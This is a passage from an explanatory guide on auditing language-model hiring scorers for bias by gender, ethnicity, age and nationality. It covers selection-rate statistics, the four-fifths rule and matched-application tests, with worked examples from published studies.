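An LLM can often infer identity from indirect cues. Keita and colleagues asked four models to guess a candidate's identity from a name and a title such as "Ms". The models identified gender in 99.9% of answers and Arab ethnicity in 93.5%, but Black ethnicity in only 45.8%. When given the full profile, which contained further cues, they identified Black candidates almost every time. A test that relies on names alone may therefore underestimate a model's bias for or against Black candidates.

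*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that LLMs identified the ethnicity of US voters with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a standard method based on surnames and neighbourhoods. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) and *Beyond the Name* (2026) both found that hobbies and languages can reveal identity even after the name is removed.

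These results show that models can infer identity when prompted to, but not that they do so, or use the inference, when scoring a candidate. To show that, researchers have to change the identity cue and check whether the score changes.

### The wording of the job ad

The job ad is part of the prompt, so it can change how a model scores the same candidate. About 2% of the postings on the Indian job portal examined in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) specified a gender, and an LLM that scores candidates against such an ad receives that preference along with the job requirements.

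Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested subtler wording with six small models. Twenty job ads used "agentic" language about competition and dominance, and twenty used "communal" language about cooperation and support. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The only information they received about the candidate was gender and that he or she was looking for work.

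Women averaged 6.72 for agentic ads and 7.53 for communal ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic wording penalises women, but the results fit a bonus for women on communal ads at least as well, because women scored only 0.13 below men on agentic ads and 0.42 above them on communal ads. Without neutral ads, there is no way to tell a penalty from a bonus. The two sets of ads also described different work, such as sales strategy and patient care. The effect persisted when the models were given the description without the job title, but a description can still reveal the occupation.

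The experiment on race was better controlled because both versions of each ad had the same job title. One version stressed equal opportunity, while the other used exclusionary phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate | Inclusive ad | Exclusionary ad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
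| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |

Black candidates' scores fell the most when the ads' wording changed from inclusive to exclusionary, but white candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings. The exclusionary wording mainly removed the large advantage that the inclusive ads had given non-white candidates. These averages combine models that differed, and one of them, Mistral, rated non-white candidates well below white ones on exclusionary ads.

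Much of the difference between groups came from explicit identity labels. Kitahara and Yamaguchi showed this in a related task, in which the models played job seekers and rated their interest in each job. Exclusionary wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when the prompt included no race, 0.68 when it included "White" and 1.60 when it included "Black or African American". They did not repeat this check for the recruiter task. They also acknowledge that a bare profile with an explicit label probably exaggerates the effect. A full résumé gives the model much more to respond to, and few applicants state their race in one.

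### Applications written by AI

A score can also depend on which AI model helped write the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them. All candidates had the same gender-neutral name. The evaluators broadly favoured letters from the same models, and several also favoured their own. Letters from two small models that run on a laptop came last. These preferences were much weaker when the evaluator was also given the CV.

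To measure the effect on a shortlist of 25, Pagan and colleagues gave all the stronger candidates letters from one model and all the weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place because different models had written the letters. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, even when the same model wrote every letter. Most of the preference came from measurable features of the text, especially how closely a letter matched the job ad and how easy it was to read.

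The advantage over people who write without AI may be larger. In simulations reported in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), candidates whose résumé summary was written by the model evaluating them were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries.

This becomes a disparity between groups only if the groups use different tools. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B use the evaluator's model, and everyone else writes without AI. Group B's selection rate would be 94% of group A's if the advantage were 23%, and 88% if it were 60%. A common US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and both ratios are above that. If everyone in group A used the model and the advantage were 60%, the ratio would fall below 80% when fewer than about 47% of group B used it.

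Pagan and colleagues argue that people who cannot pay for AI tools, who tend to be poorer, are left with the small models that scored worst. They add that this divide does not correspond exactly to gender, race or nationality, and they collected no data on who uses which tool. They also overlook free chatbots, which are easier to use than a model installed on a laptop. AI could even narrow some gaps, for example by helping applicants who write in a second language. A disparity from unequal access remains a hypothesis until someone measures, in the same study, which tools each group uses and how that affects scores.

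Equal access to writing tools would not necessarily remove the problem, because a tool may produce different text for men and women. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), AI-written German résumés still revealed the candidate's gender after researchers anonymised them and made the language gender-neutral. They revealed little about whether the candidate was of German or Turkish background. If an evaluator rewards the words that a tool tends to produce for men, men would score higher even when everyone uses the same tool and no application states a gender.

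## Testing real outcomes with group data, selection rates and score gaps

Once a scoring system is in use, its records show how candidates from each group fared. An auditor chooses the stage, period and pool of candidates to examine, and identifies each candidate's group. The auditor then compares the groups' results and tests whether chance could explain the difference. These steps measure a gap but don't explain it, and the auditor needs evidence about the job to judge whether qualifications account for it.

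### Fixing the stage, the period and the pool

Gaps at different stages of hiring can cancel out. Suppose a scoring system passes 50% of men and 30% of women, and interviewers then hire 12% of the men they see and 20% of the women. In both groups 6% of applicants get the job, so an audit of hires alone shows no gap, even though the scoring system's impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) is 0.60.

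Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC (1978) issued with three other US agencies, the agencies would usually not take action against an employer over one stage of a selection process if the whole process showed no adverse impact. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where it let Black employees who had failed a promotion test challenge that test even though the final promotions favoured Black candidates.

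The audit period should be long enough to gather useful numbers but cover only one version of the system. If the employer changes the model, the prompt or the cut-off in June, the year's totals combine results from two systems. New York City requires yearly audits of some hiring tools, and *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) advises auditors who use only part of the data, such as one region or a few months, to explain why.

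The pool is everyone who entered the stage. Mixing vacancies can create a gap that exists in none of them, as in this invented case:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Office job | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

Women do worse overall only because most of them applied for the job that was harder to get. To avoid this error, the auditor multiplies the number of women who applied for each vacancy by that vacancy's overall pass rate and adds up the results. Here that gives 200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.1 = 180 expected passes, the same as the number observed. The Mantel–Haenszel test uses the same comparison to check whether a shortfall is larger than chance would produce. New York's guidance lets auditors pool data from several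 employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different positions, so this error may make a published ratio too high or too low.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Candidates' own answers are the best source of group data. Many employers collect them on a separate form that the scorer never receives. Some people decline to answer, and those who fear discrimination may decline more often. New York requires auditors to publish the number of candidates whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, but not how many of them passed. An auditor should also calculate their pass rate, because if it is far from the average, the missing answers could be hiding a gap between groups or creating one.

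Where nobody asked, an auditor can estimate ethnicity. US financial regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to look for discrimination in lending. It starts with census figures on the ethnicity of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where each group lives:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

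The figures below are invented.

| | Share of people with this surname | Group members living in this area, per 100,000 nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 | 78% |
| White | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 4% |

The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It works better for Hispanic and Asian Americans, many of whom have distinctive surnames, than for Black Americans, who often share surnames with white people. It can also mislabel people who took a spouse's name. An auditor should use the probabilities as weights, counting this candidate as 0.78 of a Black candidate, because assigning everyone to their most likely group discards information.

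Mislabelling usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose 12% of white and 8% of Black candidates pass, a ratio of 0.67. If 10% of the people labelled white are Black and 35% of those labelled Black are white, the measured rates are 11.6% and 9.4%, and the ratio rises to 0.81. But the gap can look wider than it is if the method labels Black candidates from wealthy, mostly white areas as white, and they pass more often than other Black candidates. New York does not allow inferred labels in its required audits, but they are still better than nothing for an internal check.

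Age is easy to calculate from a date of birth, but many applications contain only a graduation year. Assuming that everyone graduates at 22 makes a 46-year-old who finished a degree in 2015 look 33. Mistakes like this move older candidates into the younger group and shrink the measured gap. Auditors should also compare several age bands, not just under and over 40. Official audit rules give little help with age, because the Uniform Guidelines do not apply to age discrimination and New York's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

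Employers seldom record candidates' nationality. In the US, many avoid asking because a rejected candidate could cite the question as evidence of discrimination. They ask only about permission to work, which many non-citizens also have. The standard ethnic categories don't reveal nationality, as "Asian" includes both US and Indian citizens. An auditor may have to use the country of a candidate's first degree as a proxy. Visa authorities know every applicant's nationality, so they could calculate score gaps between nationalities far more easily than employers can.

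EU data protection law gives ethnicity data special protection, so an organisation may process it only under listed exceptions. Explicit consent is one, but regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely. The EU's AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias, with strict safeguards. UK law expressly allows employers to process ethnicity data for equality monitoring. Gender, age and nationality are ordinary personal data in both systems, so an employer needs a lawful basis and a clear purpose to process them, but not an exception.

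Pressure to collect such data is falling in the US. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which large employers count their staff by sex and ethnicity. These reports cover employees, not applicants, but they are one reason employers use a common set of categories.

### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may also count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.

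The ratio takes no account of the number of candidates. A significance test does, by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both groups had the same underlying pass rate. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ among *n*₁ and *n*₂ candidates, and an overall pass rate *p*, the usual statistic is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Values of *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level. For the first employer below, *p* is 196 / 1,800 = 0.109, the denominator is 0.0148, and *z* is 0.025 / 0.0148 = 1.7.

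| | Smaller employer | Larger employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who advance | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 12,000 of 100,000 (12%) |
| Women who advance | 76 of 800 (9.5%) | 8,800 of 80,000 (11%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.60 to 1.04 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| *z* | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Significant at 5% | No | Yes |
| Extra women who would advance at the men's rate | 20 | 800 |

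The smaller employer fails the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. If one more woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the employer would have passed. The data also cannot rule out a real difference, because if the true rates were 12% and 9.5%, a test with this many candidates would reach significance only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 2,400 candidates of each sex.

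The larger employer passes the rule, even though chance does not credibly explain its gap and 800 women lost out. With that many candidates, even a gap of a third of a percentage point would be significant, so significance alone is weak evidence that a gap matters. The confidence interval is more useful than either verdict because it shows that the smaller employer's true ratio could be anywhere from serious to harmless, while the larger employer's is close to 0.92. With only a few dozen candidates, the formula for *z* becomes unreliable, so auditors use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly.

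The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81. But for every 1,000 Black applicants, equal rates would mean 5 more hires at the first employer and 170 more at the second. The second employer also looks worse than the first when rejection rates are compared, because it rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones, a ratio of 2.7. When most candidates pass a stage, an auditor should report both the selection ratio and the rejection ratio.

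US courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as the legal test for discrimination. Raghavan and Kim cite decisions in which a ratio below four-fifths was not enough to establish discrimination, especially in small samples, and others in which a ratio above four-fifths did not protect the employer. Software vendors still often present the rule as a measure of legal compliance.

Its official standing has weakened further. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the main employment discrimination statute. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent its own repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published agenda projected final action in November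 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. New York's rules separately require the impact ratio, so it will outlast the guidelines.

### Intersections and small groups

A system can, on average, treat men and women equally and Black and white candidates equally, while still disadvantaging Black men and white women. In a pool with four groups of equal size, 12% of white men and Black women might pass but only 8% of white women and Black men. Men, women, Black candidates and white candidates would then all have a 10% pass rate, so the gap would appear only when the results are split by sex and race together.

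Splitting the data makes the groups smaller, so one candidate can noticeably change a group's impact ratio. The worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York* has 2,571 candidates. The impact ratio is 0.98 for women overall but 0.79 for Native American women, of whom 7 of 17 passed. If one more had passed, their ratio would have been 0.90. The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. They must justify the decision and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

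The same example shows why auditors should check that their tables add up. It gives a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic candidates overall, but 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The overall table has 204 passes among 408 people, while the table split by sex has 172 among 395. The sex of the 13 extra people may not have been recorded, but 13 people cannot account for 32 extra passes. If the table split by sex is right, the Hispanic impact ratio is 0.84, not the 0.97 the city published.

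Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. With 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, testing 13 of them at the 5% level against the group with the highest pass rate would produce at least one false alarm about half the time if the comparisons were independent. The lowest ratio in the table is especially misleading because it compares the two most extreme groups, and chance alone can make their pass rates differ. If 14 groups of 100 people all had a true pass rate of 50%, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.71. With 400 people in each group, it would be about 0.84.

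The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. The auditor sorts the *p*-values, the probabilities that the significance tests produce, from smallest to largest. With 13 tests, the limit is 0.05/13 for the smallest, twice that for the second, and so on. The auditor finds the last *p*-value within its limit and reports that gap and all those before it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to as many as 90 results in one audit. The correction makes real gaps in small groups harder to confirm, so an auditor may have to follow a group with a suspected gap over a longer period.

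### Continuous scores and the median

A tool that gives each candidate a score may have no fixed cut-off, which leaves nothing to count as a pass. New York's answer is the "scoring rate", which the city's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines as the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

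This is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the top few percent. The table assumes 1,000 men and 1,000 women with bell-shaped score distributions.

| | Men and women above the median | Ratio | Men and women in the top 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men average 0.2 standard deviations higher | 540 and 460 | 0.85 | 60 and 40 | 0.67 |
| Same average, men's scores 20% more spread out | 500 and 500 | 1.00 | 65 and 35 | 0.54 |

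Both tools would pass the four-fifths rule at the median and fail it on the shortlist. With the first tool, a small difference in average scores has a larger proportional effect on selection rates at higher cut-offs. With the second, the groups' average scores are equal, so comparing them would also miss the problem. An auditor should calculate the ratio of selection rates at the employer's actual cut-off and at several others around it.

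Comparing pass rates at the real cut-off may not be enough. Raghavan and Kim point out that a developer could choose a cut-off at which groups pass at similar rates, while the ranking above it still favours one of them. If recruiters call people in order of rank, the auditor needs to check who was near the top of the list and who got a call.

Many LLMs use only a few points on the scale, so a large share of candidates can receive exactly the median score. Every rate in the audit can also change depending on whether these candidates are counted as above the median.

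### Checking scores against later performance

Selection rates don't show whether any candidate's score was accurate. If an employer records how its hires perform, an auditor can run three further tests.

The first compares error rates between groups. Yashwant and colleagues accept a difference of up to 10 percentage points, a tolerance they describe as a policy choice. The second, calibration, checks whether a score has equal meaning for each group. The third fits a regression that predicts performance from the score and the group:

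rating = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × *W* + *d* × (score × *W*)

Here *W* is 1 for women and 0 for men. If *c* and *d* are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance for men and women. Suppose that *a* = 1.0, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0. Men who score 7 and women who score 6 then both get an average rating of 3.1. Using the same cut-off of 7 for everyone would reject these women, even though they would perform as well on average as the men who pass with a 7.

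All three tests are limited because nobody observes how rejected candidates would have performed. Suppose 1,000 women apply, the employer hires the 100 with the highest scores, and 80 of them do well. The employer can't tell from its records what share of the capable women it rejected. The share could be anywhere from zero, if none of the other 900 would have done well, to 900 / 980 = 92%, if all of them would have.

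The most reliable remedy is to let through a random sample of rejected candidates. If the employer tried out 50 of the 900 rejected women and 10 did well, about 180 of the 900 were probably capable, so the system missed about 69% of capable women. The margin of error runs from 56% to 79%. Few employers would hire people against their own system's advice, but they could interview some, as long as the interviewers don't know which candidates the system rejected. This would cost less, but it would measure whether a candidate does well in an interview, which is less direct evidence of what the employer wants to know.

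A calibration test needs data only on the people who were hired, but selection can distort it too. If interviewers hold women to a higher standard than men, the women they hire will tend to outperform men with the same score. The regression would then make the score appear to underrate women, even though the unfairness came from the interviewers. Managers' ratings can add further bias. Raghavan and Kim argue that developers are better placed than courts to test error rates, because training data includes outcomes. Developers do have this data, but the outcomes usually come from people who had already been selected.

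### Eightfold's comparison with language models

The most direct published comparison of LLMs on real applications comes from Eightfold, which has a stake in the result because it sells hiring software that includes one of the models tested, Match Score. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written by four Eightfold employees, compared Match Score with nine LLMs on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Candidates had reported their own gender, ethnicity or both. Software removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés before any model scored them, and the LLMs' prompt included an instruction to ignore protected attributes.

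Anzenberg and colleagues counted scores above the median as passes, as New York does, but for Match Score they also counted scores equal to the median. They measured accuracy as the chance that a successful candidate scores higher than an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Successful" meant reaching an on-site interview, an offer or a hire.

| | Accuracy | Lowest ratio by gender | Lowest ratio by ethnicity | Lowest ratio by both |
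|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Match Score was the most accurate model and had the smallest ethnic gaps. Its lead on ethnicity is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 0.06 for Match Score and 0.04 for DeepSeek R1, the best LLM on ethnicity. GPT-4o did better than Match Score on gender.

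The accuracy result favours Match Score for reasons unrelated to how well it assesses candidates. Eightfold trained it on hiring data, while the LLMs received only a prompt. The test data also came from a bias audit of Eightfold's own tool, so recruiters may have had its scores when they decided whom to interview. If they did, Match Score was partly predicting decisions it had influenced. Getting an interview also does not show that someone would do the job well.

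In the two LLMs with published group figures, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, Asian candidates had the highest pass rates, and every ethnic group with a ratio below 0.8 was being compared with them. GPT-4o passed 76.6% of Asian, 68.5% of white, 65.9% of Black and 59.3% of Native American candidates. Compared with white candidates, no ethnic group falls below 0.8 with either model, and the lowest ratios are 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Llama 4 Maverick.

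Anzenberg and colleagues' data cannot establish their claim that the differences come from "inherent bias within the LLMs", because they pooled many kinds of jobs. If Asian candidates applied more often for jobs in which LLMs give high scores, the gap could arise without any difference between groups applying for the same job. They acknowledge that they could not account for which candidates applied for which jobs. They had the outcomes needed to compare error rates between groups but published only pass rates.

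GPT-4o passed more than two-thirds of candidates in this test, so the results are weak evidence about a shortlist of the top 5%. The study did not cover age or nationality, and newer models have replaced all nine LLMs. An outside auditor could settle much of the dispute by scoring the same résumés with current models, comparing candidates within each vacancy and using outcomes from recruiters who had never seen a Match Score.

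## Testing with matched applications

Records of real decisions can show that a scorer passes fewer women than men, but not whether gender caused the difference. A matched application test can show this because the applications differ only in an identity cue, so any systematic difference in scores must come from that cue. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues argue for this method using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Impact ratios from an LLM's ratings didn't show whether the model favoured women or the women who applied were better qualified. The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application with the same qualifications, one for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders, and had several models rate them all.

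The method works better on software than on employers. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so field researchers have to vary the jobs and schools within a pair. Auditors can send exact copies under different names to a scorer that has no memory between requests. They also assign each version to a group, so they don't have to work out which group an applicant belongs to. To calculate their impact ratios, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had to judge applicants' race from interview videos. Their *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* reports that two coders agreed on race for 90% of a sample of 50.

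### Jobs and base applications

The auditor starts with real job postings of the kind the system handles and uses the employer's own prompt and settings. Gao and colleagues used 6,007 entry-level US postings, sampled to match the firms in the large field experiment of 2019–2021. An employer can use its own recent vacancies and should cover several occupations, because a model's bias can differ between them.

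Next, the auditor needs base applications from which to make the versions. Real applications make the test more realistic than invented ones would, but real applications contain traces of the original person. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, and also mentions of a husband, a wife or children that might contradict the new identity.

Most base applications should score close to the cut-off. If a name shifts a score by 0.2 points out of 10, it cannot change the decision on a candidate who is 2 points from the cut-off. The auditor can score the applications once without identity cues and keep those just above or below the cut-off. This makes the test more sensitive but exaggerates the effect on the whole pool. If a fifth of real candidates are that close and the cue makes no difference to the rest, a gap of 1.2 percentage points among borderline candidates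 is a gap of 0.24 percentage points overall.

Yashwant and colleagues also include candidates who clearly don't match the job. A test limited to well-qualified candidates could miss a scorer that raises the score of everyone in a favoured group, including unqualified people. A smaller set of clearly mismatched candidates, with results reported separately, tests for this.

### Choosing the identity cue

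No cue changes only the protected attribute. For each cue, the table lists what other information it may convey to the scorer, and a comparison that helps to separate the effect of that information from the effect of the attribute.

| Cue | What else it may signal | Helpful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Social class, foreignness, generation | Many names, matched on these traits |
| Title | "Mrs." also signals marriage | "Ms." against "Mr." |
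| Membership of an ethnic association | Leadership, volunteering, political views | A similar role in an association with no ethnic link |
| Graduation year | Length of experience, how recent the training is | Several versions of the older candidate's work history |
| Stated nationality | A possible need for a visa | Permission to work stated in every version |
| Foreign degree | Unfamiliar or different training | The same degree with different nationalities |
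| Extra language | A useful skill | Another language of equal use in the job |
| Work-permit status | The cost and delay of sponsorship | The same nationality with and without a permit |

Names are the most common cue for ethnicity and gender. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 11,530 people in the US about 1,000 names. Respondents associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower income and lower social class than white names. When told the person's degree, they still placed Black names in a lower class, although the difference was much smaller for an Ivy League degree. Listing qualifications on a résumé may therefore weaken the class signal without removing it.

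Names can also make someone seem foreign. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the person had a Hispanic name rather than a white one. They were more likely to assume citizenship when an Asian surname followed an English first name. A test that gives all its Asian candidates English first names could therefore miss a penalty for seeming foreign.

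A third complication is that first names also suggest age. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) had participants guess people's ages from 228 first names, and the average guess ranged from 16 for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. Participants guessed younger ages for the Black names than for the white names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, which later researchers have often reused. If a test uses those names, differences in scores may therefore reflect perceived age as well as race. Choosing names by birth records doesn't solve the problem, because participants' guesses often differed from the actual average age of people with a given name.

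Auditors can choose names that match on these traits. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. Matching on class brings the test closer to the effect of ethnicity alone. But if real Black candidates tend to have names that recruiters associate with a lower class, a test with matched names understates the disadvantage those candidates face. The audit report should state whether it measured the effect of ethnicity alone or this overall disadvantage.

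All these ratings come from people, and an LLM may read a name differently. The auditor should ask the model, in a separate session, to identify the candidate's group from the finished application. In most of Gaebler and colleagues' checks, the answer matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. If the model often can't identify the group, the audit may find no bias only because the cue was too weak.

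One or two names per group are not enough, because a difference between groups could come from the particular names chosen. Suppose the pass rates for individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With five names per group, the choice of names alone gives the gap between two groups a margin of error of 1.2 points, however many applications the auditor scores. With 20 names per group the margin is 0.6 points, and with 100 it is 0.3.

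The number of names used per group varies widely between studies. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used five names for each combination of race and gender, and Gaebler and colleagues used 20. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 40 first names per group and gave the male and female versions the same surname, so that surnames could not affect the gender comparison.

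The conclusion of a test can depend on the cue used to signal identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling that the user was Black or white by first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The gap between Black and white users varied in size with the cue and sometimes reversed.

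Tonneau and colleagues also report that three name lists with little overlap shifted the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. But the shifts for Black and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so the figure seems mostly to reflect the effect of adding any name. It doesn't show that the three lists would give similar estimates of bias. A hiring audit should use at least two types of cue and report the results for each separately.

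### Age and nationality

Testers usually signal age with a graduation year, but people who graduated earlier have normally worked longer. Suppose a younger candidate graduated in 2016 and an older one in 1991. If both résumés list the same ten years of work, the older candidate has 25 years unaccounted for, which the scorer may treat as a gap. If the older candidate lists 35 years of work, the two differ in experience as well as age. Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, warn that giving older and younger applicants similar experience may bias a test.

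An auditor can run both versions, plus a third that lists the last ten years and notes that earlier jobs are omitted. If the older candidate scores lower in all three, neither the gap nor the extra experience is enough to explain the result. If the older candidate scores lower only in the first version, where the gap is unexplained, the scorer is probably penalising missing years. That could still harm older people who shorten their résumés.

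Neumark and colleagues also warn that older applicants may vary more in skills that a résumé doesn't show. An employer looking for exceptional people has more reason to take a chance on someone from a more varied group, which could hide discrimination in a field experiment. An LLM receives only the text, so this problem arises only if the model has learned to associate older applicants with greater variation.

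Nationality is even harder to test, because the cues that usually signal it can also be relevant to the job. The auditor can vary these cues separately. In this invented example, every candidate has permission to work, and the table shows the share who pass.

| | Local degree | Foreign degree |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 60% | 50% |
| Foreign national | 58% | 48% |

Comparing only local citizens who have local degrees with foreign nationals who have foreign degrees would show a gap of 12 points, which an auditor might call nationality bias. The full table shows that 2 points come from stated nationality and 10 from the degree. The 10 points may still be unlawful if the degrees are equivalent, but the employer would have to defend a rule about degrees rather than one about nationality.

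Tests of nationality also need to control for permission to work. "Indian citizen" on its own may suggest that the employer would have to sponsor a visa, so a lower score could reflect either nationality or the expected cost of sponsorship. "Indian citizen, permanent resident" should avoid this ambiguity.

### Making and scoring the versions

Only the cue should differ between the versions of an application. A program can compare the texts and reject any pair with other differences, as Keita and colleagues' program did. This check matters most when an LLM writes the versions, because the LLM may change the description of the candidate's skills along with the name.

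Yashwant and colleagues propose checking for such changes by measuring how much each version's similarity to the job description differs from the original's. But their audit tests this same similarity score for bias. If the score fell because the ranking model penalised a woman's name, the check would wrongly flag a change in her qualifications. Comparing the text of the two versions directly avoids this problem.

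Some tests deliberately change several things at once. Keita and colleagues made female versions of résumés with a woman's name and words such as "empathetic", and male versions with a man's name and words such as "decisive". For 300 résumés, they also combined the man's name with the female-coded words and the woman's name with the male-coded words. This let them separate the part of the total gap due to the name, title and pronouns from the part due to the wording.

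The auditor then submits the versions in random order, each in a new session. Providers sometimes update their models without notice, so an auditor who scored all the men on Monday and all the women on Friday could mistake an update for bias. Keita and colleagues had to score the Arab women in a second run for one model, and they flag those results. If the scorer compares several candidates at once, each group should appear equally often in every position, since position can affect the result.

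A model can give different answers to identical requests. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its next token, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. At the models' default settings, Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same application varied by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The auditor should score some unchanged applications several times to learn how often the decision changes anyway. After that, new base applications are usually a better use of the budget than more repeats, because repeats reduce only the random variation in the model's answers.

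An audit also needs to count how often the model fails to give a usable rating for each group, because dropping those cases could bias the comparison. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, the model Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating for 26% of applications, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian candidates than for white candidates.

### Comparing within pairs

For yes/no decisions, the auditor sorts the pairs by which versions passed. In this invented test, each of 5,000 base applications has one version for group A and one for group B.

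| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 2,580 | 180 | 2,760 |
| A fails | 120 | 2,120 | 2,240 |
| Total | 2,700 | 2,300 | 5,000 |

Group A passes 55.2% of the time and group B 54.0%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 300 discordant pairs, in which only one version passed, because (180 − 120) / 5,000 = 1.2%. If identity made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, like 300 coin tosses. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for chance. With *b* pairs in favour of A and *c* in favour of B, the version that Gao and colleagues use is

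χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 1)² / 300 = 11.6

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of 11.6 or more about once in 1,500 tests. Subtracting 1 is a small correction for approximating counts with a smooth curve, and without it the statistic is 12.0. With fewer than 25 discordant pairs, Yashwant and colleagues calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

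The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 1.9 points. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 55.2% with 54.0% as if they came from separate people would get a *z* of only 1.2 and miss the effect.

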